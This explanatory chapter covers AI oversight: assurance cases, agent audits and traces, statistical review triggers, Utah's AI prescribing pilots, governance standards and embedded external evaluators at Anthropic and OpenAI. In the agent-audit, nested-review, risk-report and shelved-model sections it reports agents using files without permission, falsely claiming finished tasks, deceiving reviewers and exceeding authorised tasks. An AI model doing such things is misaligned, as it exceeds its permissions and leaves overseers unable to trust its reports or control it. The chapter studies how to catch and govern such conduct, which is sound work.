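### Ethics assurance cases

A design history file can run to hundreds of pages without explaining why the company thought the evidence was good enough. An ethics assurance case, like the one for the imaginary robotaxi service, supplies this explanation by linking each principle to evidence. In Burr and Leslie's six-step method for building one, the developers state a claim, define its terms, choose how to argue for it, state the argument's assumptions, break the claim into smaller ones, and attach evidence to each.

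Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, were the first to try the template from Porter and colleagues on a real system. Dora is an AI system that phones patients, for example after cataract surgery, and works out whether they need to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts in the UK's National Health Service had commissioned it. One strand of an argument about Dora could look like this:

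- Principle: using the system should not cause unjustified harm.
- Claim: Dora rarely misses a patient who needs a clinician.
- Evidence: in one study, Dora picked out 94% of the patients an eye specialist would have picked out. The 95% confidence interval ran from 85% to 98%.
- Assumption: the patients and the software are much the same as they were in the study.

A later reviewer can question any line of this without repeating the whole audit. They might accept the figures but argue that 94% is too low, especially as the study can't rule out that Dora misses about one such patient in seven. Or they might ask whether the developer has since changed the commercial service that transcribes patients' speech, in which case the assumption may be false.

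The most useful findings were about clinicians. Dora's developer had already carried out an FMEA, which Kaas and colleagues used as evidence that it was managing risks to patients' health and data. An FMEA shows that the developer has thought about failures, but testing is needed to show whether its precautions work. The template also requires claims about everyone else the system affects, and there was much less evidence for these. If Dora handles the easy calls, clinicians may burn out faster on the hard ones, and trainees get less practice. Individual clinicians also have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, but might be blamed for its mistakes.

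Some of these problems are hard to fix without losing the benefits. Dora can call 80 patients at once, so no clinician can listen to every conversation and step in when needed. Kaas and colleagues left open whether this limits clinicians' autonomy too much, and planned to revisit the question with more people. They intend such cases to be used before release, based on trials, and again afterwards, when the real effects are known.

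The results were provisional. The six authors worked through the template themselves in four workshops, and three of them were employees of Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Patients and clinicians from outside the team might have objected to things the authors found acceptable.

### Audits of fast-changing systems and AI agents

Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and most AI development as the opposite. Aircraft makers test against detailed written requirements, but AI teams often work in short cycles with few of them, so auditors may have nothing to compare the product with. Changing one source of data can also alter a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, so old test results may not apply to the new version.

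AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, are harder to review. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a company should document every change to an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model, and retest whatever the change affects. Auditors also have to examine more than an agent's answer, because the agent can reach the right answer after opening files it had no permission to use. *AgentAudit* (2026) therefore proposes auditing the trace, the log of what an agent did at each step.

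Pan and colleagues also adapt FMEA to agents. For an unsafe action, such as deleting the wrong files, their table lists possible causes (unclear instructions or too many permissions), warning signs (an attempt to use someone's password) and precautions (asking a person to confirm, and being able to undo the action). They do not score likelihood in this table, and there are good reasons to be wary of such scores. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2025) noted that there was little data on how agents fail in real use. A year later, Pan and colleagues could cite several incidents, but incident reports rarely include how many tasks the agents had done, so a reader can't tell whether ten failures came from a thousand tasks, which would be alarming, or from a hundred million, which might not be.

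Likelihood is hardest to estimate for the most serious failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training rewards an AI system for tricking its human reviewers, and the system later causes serious damage in pursuit of its own goals. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the likelihood as "low but non-zero". Nobody can turn that likelihood into a reliable number, but the paper reasonably treats the severity as enough to justify a large investment in prevention.

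Suppose one agent checks another's work, and each misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, we could multiply the two rates, and only 1% of errors would get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. If both agents missed exactly the same errors, 10% would get through.

Companies may still want AI to do some of the auditing, because people can't read every trace. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates SMACTR as a repeatable way to run an audit, but finds that no existing framework combines governance, monitoring and auditing well enough to check agents continuously. *EAIR* (2026) tests one part of this with an AI auditor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The auditor inspected 100 traces from seven systems for running teams of agents, and reported at least one problem in each system. That result is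 easy to reach, since the auditor had at least nine traces from every system and a reported problem need not have harmed anyone.

The AI auditor also had less information than a SMACTR auditor would. All 100 traces included at least one step that did not specify who was receiving the message, and the auditor was instructed not to guess at permissions or policies missing from the log. For example, if an agent shared a customer's file and the log did not include the company's rules on sharing, the auditor could report what the agent had done but not whether the company allowed it. To find out, someone would have to ask for the rules, as SMACTR's auditors do before testing.

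## Deciding when to review again

The lending model and its applicants will change after release, so the bank's committee should decide in advance what will trigger the next review. The trigger can be a date, an event such as a complaint, or a measured value that passes a threshold.

### Dates, events and thresholds

A yearly review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem, so no one has to accuse a colleague of a mistake to start it. But if a problem begins at a random time, the next yearly review is six months away on average. Quarterly reviews cut that to about six weeks, but the committee has to meet four times as often and will usually find that little has changed.

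Events can start a review much sooner. The bank might hold one whenever the engineers release a new version, a large employer closes or a refused applicant complains. But somebody has to recognise and report the event, and engineers who want to avoid a review can call a new version a "refresh". Slow changes may involve no event. If the share of group B's applicants who would repay falls by half a point a month, no single month will stand out.

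A threshold on a measured value can catch slow changes like this one, and software can check it every day. However, it can't catch anything the bank doesn't measure. The nurse's case would not have triggered a review this way, because nobody was counting refusals of people with career breaks. The bank therefore needs all three kinds of trigger, with a review due as soon as any of them applies.

### The triple-gate framework

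In *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, Jasper Catapang proposes building triggers into the software that engineers use to release and run a model. The framework has four stages: collecting data, training, deployment and monitoring. At each stage, the system has to pass three "gates":

- The metric gate compares measurements, such as the gap between two groups, with thresholds.
- The governance gate covers legal and procedural matters, such as whether the team has the right to use its data and whether a person has approved a high-risk use.
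- The eco gate compares energy use, carbon emissions and water use with a budget.

The software responds with "pass", "block" or "throttle" (which limits use of the system), and logs the measurement, the threshold and the reason. One failed check is enough to block a release.

Catapang's main example is a customer-support chatbot that works in several languages. Each language must make up at least 10% of the training data. During training, the team has to act if the chatbot's suggestions favour one gender by more than 10 percentage points. After release, retraining is triggered by more than five reports of harm in a month or by a large enough shift in the chatbot's answers over 30 days, which the software measures with a statistic called KL divergence.

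Some failures also require sign-off from someone in a named role. If the gap between language groups is too large, the software blocks the release and opens a ticket with examples, and a responsible-AI reviewer can approve the release only after the model passes a new check. If answers become more toxic after training, the software restores the last version that passed, and the safety lead must approve the fix and the new tests. If predicted emissions exceed the budget, the software limits or blocks the release and suggests a smaller model. The platform's owner then records the trade-offs and signs the release record.

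These gates are stronger than an audit report that managers can ignore, because they stop the release until someone deals with the failure. But small details of a rule can affect whether anyone looks at a problem. In one example, the chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another. Catapang writes that a threshold of "above 0.1" would flag this gap, but the gap is exactly 0.1, so software that followed the rule would let it through. The limit of five harm reports is very strict for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a month and lenient for one that answers a few hundred. Catapang also suggests tracking harm per 10,000 interactions, which is a better basis for a trigger. Automatic retraining is only single-loop learning, so it can't replace a review.

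Catapang admits that companies may choose lenient thresholds so that nothing gets blocked, and wants them to set thresholds in advance, justify them and have them independently reviewed. The framework has no results yet. To test it, Catapang plans to collect 150 proposed changes and 40 incidents, have reviewers label each one safe or risky without seeing the gates' results, and count the gates' errors. Forty incidents would give only a rough estimate of how often the gates miss risky cases. If all 40 were risky and the gates missed four, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 24%.

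### How much data a threshold needs

Measurements vary by chance, so a threshold can trigger a review when nothing has changed, or fail to trigger one when something has. Suppose the model has been approving 80% of the people in group B who would repay, and the committee wants to know if this falls to 75%. For now, assume the bank can tell who would repay.

The committee has to choose how often it will accept each kind of mistake. A common choice is 5% significance and 80% power. This means that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real fall of the chosen size 80% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the number of applicants needed in each period is roughly:

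n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 applicants who would repay. Only 40% of the applicants in group B would repay, so the bank needs about 2,700 applications from the group before the change and another 2,700 after it.

If 1,000 people from group B apply each month, the wait depends heavily on the size of the fall:

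| Fall in approvals among those who would repay | Such applicants needed in each period | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 3 weeks |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | Just under 3 months |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 16 months |

A quarterly test is therefore suitable for detecting a five-point fall. A monthly test would include only 400 people who would repay, and would miss the fall about six times in ten. The bank could easily misread that result as evidence that nothing had changed. Falls in smaller groups take longer to detect, so a statistical threshold protects those groups least.

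Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If the bank runs ten reviews on fresh data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is the same for a single review with ten unrelated measurements, which is a problem for a gate that blocks a release whenever any check fails.

The bank could use a 0.5% significance level for each of the ten reviews, which would keep the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5%. It would then need about 1,860 applicants who would repay in each period, or 70% more. It would take fewer resources to have an analyst look into the first alarm and call the full committee only if the problem persists in the next batch. This would delay the response to a real problem, so it suits a small rise in refusals better than a fault that could ruin people.

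The committee still has to decide how large a change matters. A fall of a tenth of a point could be statistically significant across millions of applications, though few people would think it warranted a meeting. If there were only a few hundred applications, a fall of five points might not be significant even though it had harmed applicants.

### The mistakes a lender cannot see

The bank can't tell which refused applicants would have repaid, so a rise in wrongful refusals may not show up in its records. The table below shows 1,000 applicants from group B before a change and in two possible situations after it. In the first, the model gets worse and approves only 75% of those who would repay. In the second, fewer applicants would repay, but the model still approves 80% of those who would.

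| | Before | The model gets worse | Fewer people would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 400 | 375 |
| Approved, and repay | 320 | 300 | 300 |
| Approved, and default | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 | 100 | 75 |

The bank can see only the two middle rows, which are identical in both situations, but wrongful refusals rise by a quarter in one and fall slightly in the other. The committee couldn't tell from these totals which had happened, even if it collected more of the same data.

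The bank could get the missing evidence by lending to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, but this would be very expensive as a routine check. In this example, about 14% of refused applicants would have repaid before the model got worse, and 17% afterwards. Detecting that difference with the same significance and power would take about 2,400 such loans in each period, of which about 2,000 would default. The bank could lend only to people just below the cut-off, who are more likely to repay, but it would then learn little about people further below it.

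The lender could also look at refused applicants who borrowed from another lender. That is cheaper, but those borrowers may differ from people whom every lender refused, and they may have paid a different interest rate.

The bank has a strong reason to keep complaints and appeals as triggers for review, however good its statistics are, because a single well-documented appeal can expose a fault that doesn't show up in the repayment records. If loan officers start to reverse more of the model's refusals on appeal, the committee should find out why. The number of appeals doesn't measure how many people the model wrongly refused, since many of them will never appeal.

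### Nested reviews for AI agents

People who oversee AI agents have the opposite difficulty, because they can often see far more than they have time to read. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent that handles email and meetings for the head of a research group, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, she might as well do the work herself, but if she read only a monthly summary, she could miss things she cares about.

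They propose that she write down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. She then revises these instructions through reviews at four timescales:

1. During a session, the agent flags an action and waits for her decision.
2. At the end of each working interval, she looks at what it has done.
3. At longer intervals, she looks for patterns across many tasks, alone or with people the agent's work affects.
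4. At milestones, such as a new job or project, she reconsiders the instructions more broadly.

The longer reviews use material from the shorter ones. For example, the agent might turn down meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary or short notice. Over a week, most of the people it turns away might be students who want supervision, because students tend to ask late. She would object to that pattern, but no single refusal would have given her a reason to step in. Once she sees the pattern, she can change the instructions to give students priority.

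Small numbers are less of a problem here than at the bank, because she can read the agent's reasons and see that short notice keeps counting against students. The count alone could mislead her. If the agent usually declines 30% of requests and ten students ask in a week, it will decline six or more of them by chance about one week in twenty.

Reviews during a session are the least dependable if they rely on the agent to notice its own problems. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, so they also want monitors outside the agent that can alert a person. They add that changes to the instructions must take effect before the next review, or the reviewer will be judging work the agent did under the old instructions.

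The proposal is a philosophical account, and nobody has yet shown that a busy person could keep up with the reviews. Baum and colleagues accept that an overseer without enough time and good tools will fail. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which people keep to the review schedule and fill in the records without changing anything. If an agent can't meet the conditions for proper oversight in a high-risk use, they think its owner should postpone using it.

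### Utah's prescribing pilots

Some organisations plan to review less often as they gain confidence in a system. Utah has a programme that temporarily relaxes state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In one pilot, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that adults apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

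- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, physicians review a sample each week.

The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and allows changes to the proposal only if every party agrees in writing.

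According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots move to lighter supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". A tool typically has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work, and it stays at its current stage if it misses a benchmark. Treating a set number of patients is not supposed to be enough for a company to advance.

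The state has already revised one of these rules. An earlier pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally qualify for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 in each group of medications and the office's approval. The old rule could have let many easy renewals for common drugs count as evidence about drugs the physicians had hardly seen. The office also removed two drugs from the pilot, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

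Even if physicians reviewed 100 cases in the first stage and found no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 250 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 1.2%. A 3% error rate might be tolerable for a mild acne cream, but not for a heart drug.

High agreement with physicians is also hard to interpret. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. To judge such a figure, it helps to know how often physicians agree with one another. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early data came from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent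 review.

Refusing a safe renewal is usually less serious than approving a dangerous one, but both lower the agreement rate by the same amount. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly requires separate monthly agreement figures for approvals and refusals.

Later reviews will miss more individual mistakes. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the US law firm Dinsmore, says the random sample will eventually cover about 10% of Doctronic's renewals. Any one dangerous renewal would then have about a 90% chance of not being reviewed. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), by the US consumer group Public Citizen, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in staged designs like these.

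In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it would not justify the later phases, when physicians no longer approve each renewal in advance.

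A company that loosens oversight in stages should also decide what would make it tighten oversight again. A serious error is one trigger. A new version of the underlying model is another, because results from the first 100 patients are evidence only about the version used to treat them. If the bank let its model approve small loans without a loan officer, it could have officers again review the first few hundred applications after every major update.

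### Review cycles in standards and law

Organisations that would rather not design their own cycle can start from an existing framework, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three. "Map" means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" means assessing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and acting on them. At the bank, the committee might map the risk to people with career breaks, measure how much a break lowers their scores, and manage the risk by changing the model.

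The ISO/IEC 42001 standard, which follows plan-do-check-act, is more formal, and organisations can have an outside body certify that they meet it. It requires internal audits, senior management reviews and risk assessments at planned intervals. The audits check whether the organisation is following the standard and its own rules. The management reviews cover the whole system, taking account of audit results and changes in circumstances. The organisation must also assess risks when something significant changes. When someone finds a failure, the organisation must correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. It must keep improving the system even when nothing has failed.

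The EU's AI Act will make a cycle of review compulsory for high-risk systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 9 requires the provider (here the bank, since it built the model) to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. It must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release. The provider must then use those data to look for new risks under Article 9.

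These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

All three frameworks combine dates, events and measured values, but leave most of the details to the organisation:

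| | Dates | Events | Measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The organisation sets how often to review | Incidents and errors | The organisation sets how much risk it will tolerate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Audits and management reviews at intervals the organisation plans | Significant changes; failures to meet requirements | The organisation chooses what to measure |
| EU AI Act | "Regular" review, with no fixed interval | Serious incidents; substantial modifications to the system | The provider sets metrics and thresholds before testing |

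This flexibility is reasonable, because the same interval could not suit both a lending model and a surgical robot. But the bank could follow any of the three and still have to decide whether to review quarterly or yearly, and whether a 10-point gap is too large. Catapang makes a similar complaint about the NIST framework, which encourages thresholds without specifying any.

### When an ethical question becomes a compliance item

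*capAI* (2022) is a procedure meant to combine ethical review with legal compliance. It covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and produces three documents. The first is a detailed internal review, which the company keeps confidential unless the document is needed for a contract or legal case. The second is a summary for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. The third is a scorecard of the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and other outsiders.

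The procedure dates from March 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, so the bank would have to check each step against the final law. It also describes the scorecard as optional in one place and as something all interested parties should receive in another. Without the scorecard, a refused applicant would see only the summary in the database.

Its designers want companies to go beyond the law, and they recommend the procedure even for low-risk systems. Going beyond the law is hard because people treat a question differently once it is on a compliance list. The bank's committee might ask, "Are we treating people with career breaks fairly?" On a list, this could become, "Has the team documented its tests for bias?" The team could truthfully answer yes without having thought about career breaks.

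The law can also settle a question so firmly that people forget it was ever open. The *capAI* report gives the example of car insurance, where women are safer drivers on average but insurers may not use gender to set the price. Because of that rule, insurers don't have to decide whether it is fairer to charge people by their group's risk or to ignore gender. But their staff may then never ask whether the same reasoning applies to a customer's age or postcode.

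On the other hand, a compliance item is much harder to skip, because it has a deadline, someone has to sign it, and managers will usually pay for the work. An engineer who is worried about bias only has to persuade a manager that the law requires a test, not that fairness matters. If rival banks have to run the same test, a careful bank is also less likely to lose business to a careless one. Teams lose very little by making a checklist of questions that have a settled answer, such as whether they kept their test records.

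The bank could get most of these benefits by making the review compulsory while leaving part of its agenda open. The compliance list would require the committee to meet by a set date, hear from refused applicants and record its reasons. At each meeting, someone would also have to bring a case that none of the written requirements covers.

If a long run of reviews changes nothing, the model may be working well, or the committee may not be checking the files carefully. One way to find out is to mix in a few invented files with known faults, such as a refusal based only on a career break, and see whether the reviewers notice the faults.

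## Who oversees, and what they can stop

Reviewers who notice a planted fault may still be unable to do much about a real one. That depends on which of four powers they have:

- to see, by reading the data, testing the model and questioning staff;
- to advise managers, who can take the advice or leave it;
- to publish what they find, even if managers would rather they didn't;
- to stop a release, or take a system offline.

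Suppose the bank's committee finds that the model is again marking people down for career breaks. If the committee can only see and advise, it writes to the head of lending, who may decide that a fix can wait until next year. If it can also publish its findings, the head of lending has to consider how that decision will look to customers and regulators. If it can stop the model, the head of lending has to convince the committee before the bank can use it again. Any of these powers is weaker if the bank can withdraw it as soon as the committee uses it. The same worry applies to the board in Ethics as a Service.

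### Advisers at Google, Axon and SAP

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on hard cases under its AI principles. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

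Google needed nobody's consent to close the council after nine days, which shows how little protection a body has when it exists only because a company wants it. The council never gave any advice, so it is unknown whether Google would have listened.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted much longer. In 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against a small trial of Taser-carrying drones for police use. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools, which went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. The board objected publicly, and within days Axon had paused the project and nine of the 12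 members had resigned.

The board had the same powers in both cases, so its success in 2019 depended on Axon's willingness to agree. In 2022, the members' public criticism achieved what their vote had not, although many other people were also criticising the drones. By resigning in protest, the members who felt most strongly also gave up their chance to advise on what Axon did next.

SAP, a German maker of business software, divides oversight of AI between an internal steering committee of executives and an external panel of experts from universities, politics and business. It announced both in September 2018. The panel helps to develop SAP's AI principles. Under the company's AI ethics policy, teams take high-risk uses to the internal committee, and SAP rules out some uses altogether.

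This arrangement lets SAP employees stop a product, while the outsiders only advise. It has lasted longer than Google's council, perhaps partly because the panel can't obstruct SAP's business. At the bank, a similar panel could help define fairness but might never hear about the nurse.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In 2026, several AI companies began sharing much more with outsiders. One of the main outside evaluators is METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. METR relies on donations for funding and on the companies for access to their models.

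In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public facts appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

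In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's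 reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The study includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

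That table is useful because it shows readers where they are relying on METR's word. Without it, they might have assumed that all the evidence had been published. But they still can't check the unpublished evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, so METR's conclusions depend heavily on its judgement as well as its honesty.

### An outside judgement on a company's own assessment

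METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, which broadly means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section resembles an assurance case because its overall rating depends on a series of claims, some of which Anthropic breaks into smaller ones. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the assessment.

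Anthropic rated this risk "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low". METR had to judge whether the evidence supported the new rating.

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

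METR accepted Anthropic's answer but not much of the reasoning behind it, and that matters for the next review. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the rating might still hold for a more capable model. But if the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, every large gain in capability is a reason to assess it again.

METR had less access for this review than its six embedded staff later received. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and none to its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can't judge how a company uses a veto from published reviews, because they wouldn't see any review it blocked.

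With more access, METR challenged Anthropic's judgement about an early-warning threshold for the danger that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A second opinion is especially useful here because a company that sets a threshold and also decides whether it has crossed it has an incentive to say it hasn't.

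Published criticism can also lead a company to revise its work. In May, METR (2026) reported that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for planned changes, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. This is close to the review cycle that Morley and colleagues wanted, although METR reviewed the argument for a system's safety and could not hold back the system itself.

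### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert the means by which people align or control them. It has six people inside OpenAI for four months.
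- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Its pilot lasts six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can publish, but OpenAI kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI issued for outside assessments in September already included time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that would affect whether people should trust a product they already use.

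Apollo's terms address some of the ways a company could abuse these rights. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to describe the limits of its own work an essential part of the agreement.

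Conversations with staff are more restricted. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about its mistakes.

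*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

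Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but one of those terms bars it from publishing results about such models. If that model turned out to deceive its users, the board's committee would hear about it, but the public would not, at least from Transluce. The arrangement could still do a lot of good if the committee is willing to act.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics raised the same problem with the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.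 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for starting voluntarily, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. That seems fair. Many of the restrictions have a reasonable purpose, and caution makes sense in a first pilot, but Altman had promised something broader.

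### A release that OpenAI stopped

None of these outsiders can stop a release, but OpenAI stopped one itself when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the September 2026 Reuters article "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised.

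Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence than a policy that promises to stop unsafe releases, because it is expensive. OpenAI had a standard, tested the model against it and accepted the result. It later wrote in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

But one cancelled release can't show how often the standard has any effect. Outsiders would also need to know how many other models fell short and what OpenAI did with them. The decision was also OpenAI's own. If its leaders had chosen to release the model and promise a fix later, the law might have given someone grounds to object, but the internal review would not have bound them.

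### Three dismissals

Less than two weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026).

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

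Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the messages and knowing how the company treated similar breaches.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An engineer who is unsure what she may tell METR now has a strong reason to tell it less. Clear written rules, such as ones naming pre-approved contacts, would help her. But if her concern is about her own manager, a rule that includes the company in the conversation may be enough to keep her quiet.

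### Knowledge against independence

The trade-off that Raji and colleagues described between internal and external auditors suggests that overseers in general tend to be less independent when they are better informed. The company decides who gets inside information and on what terms, so outsiders who want to learn more must accept its conditions, and employees who share too much can lose their jobs.

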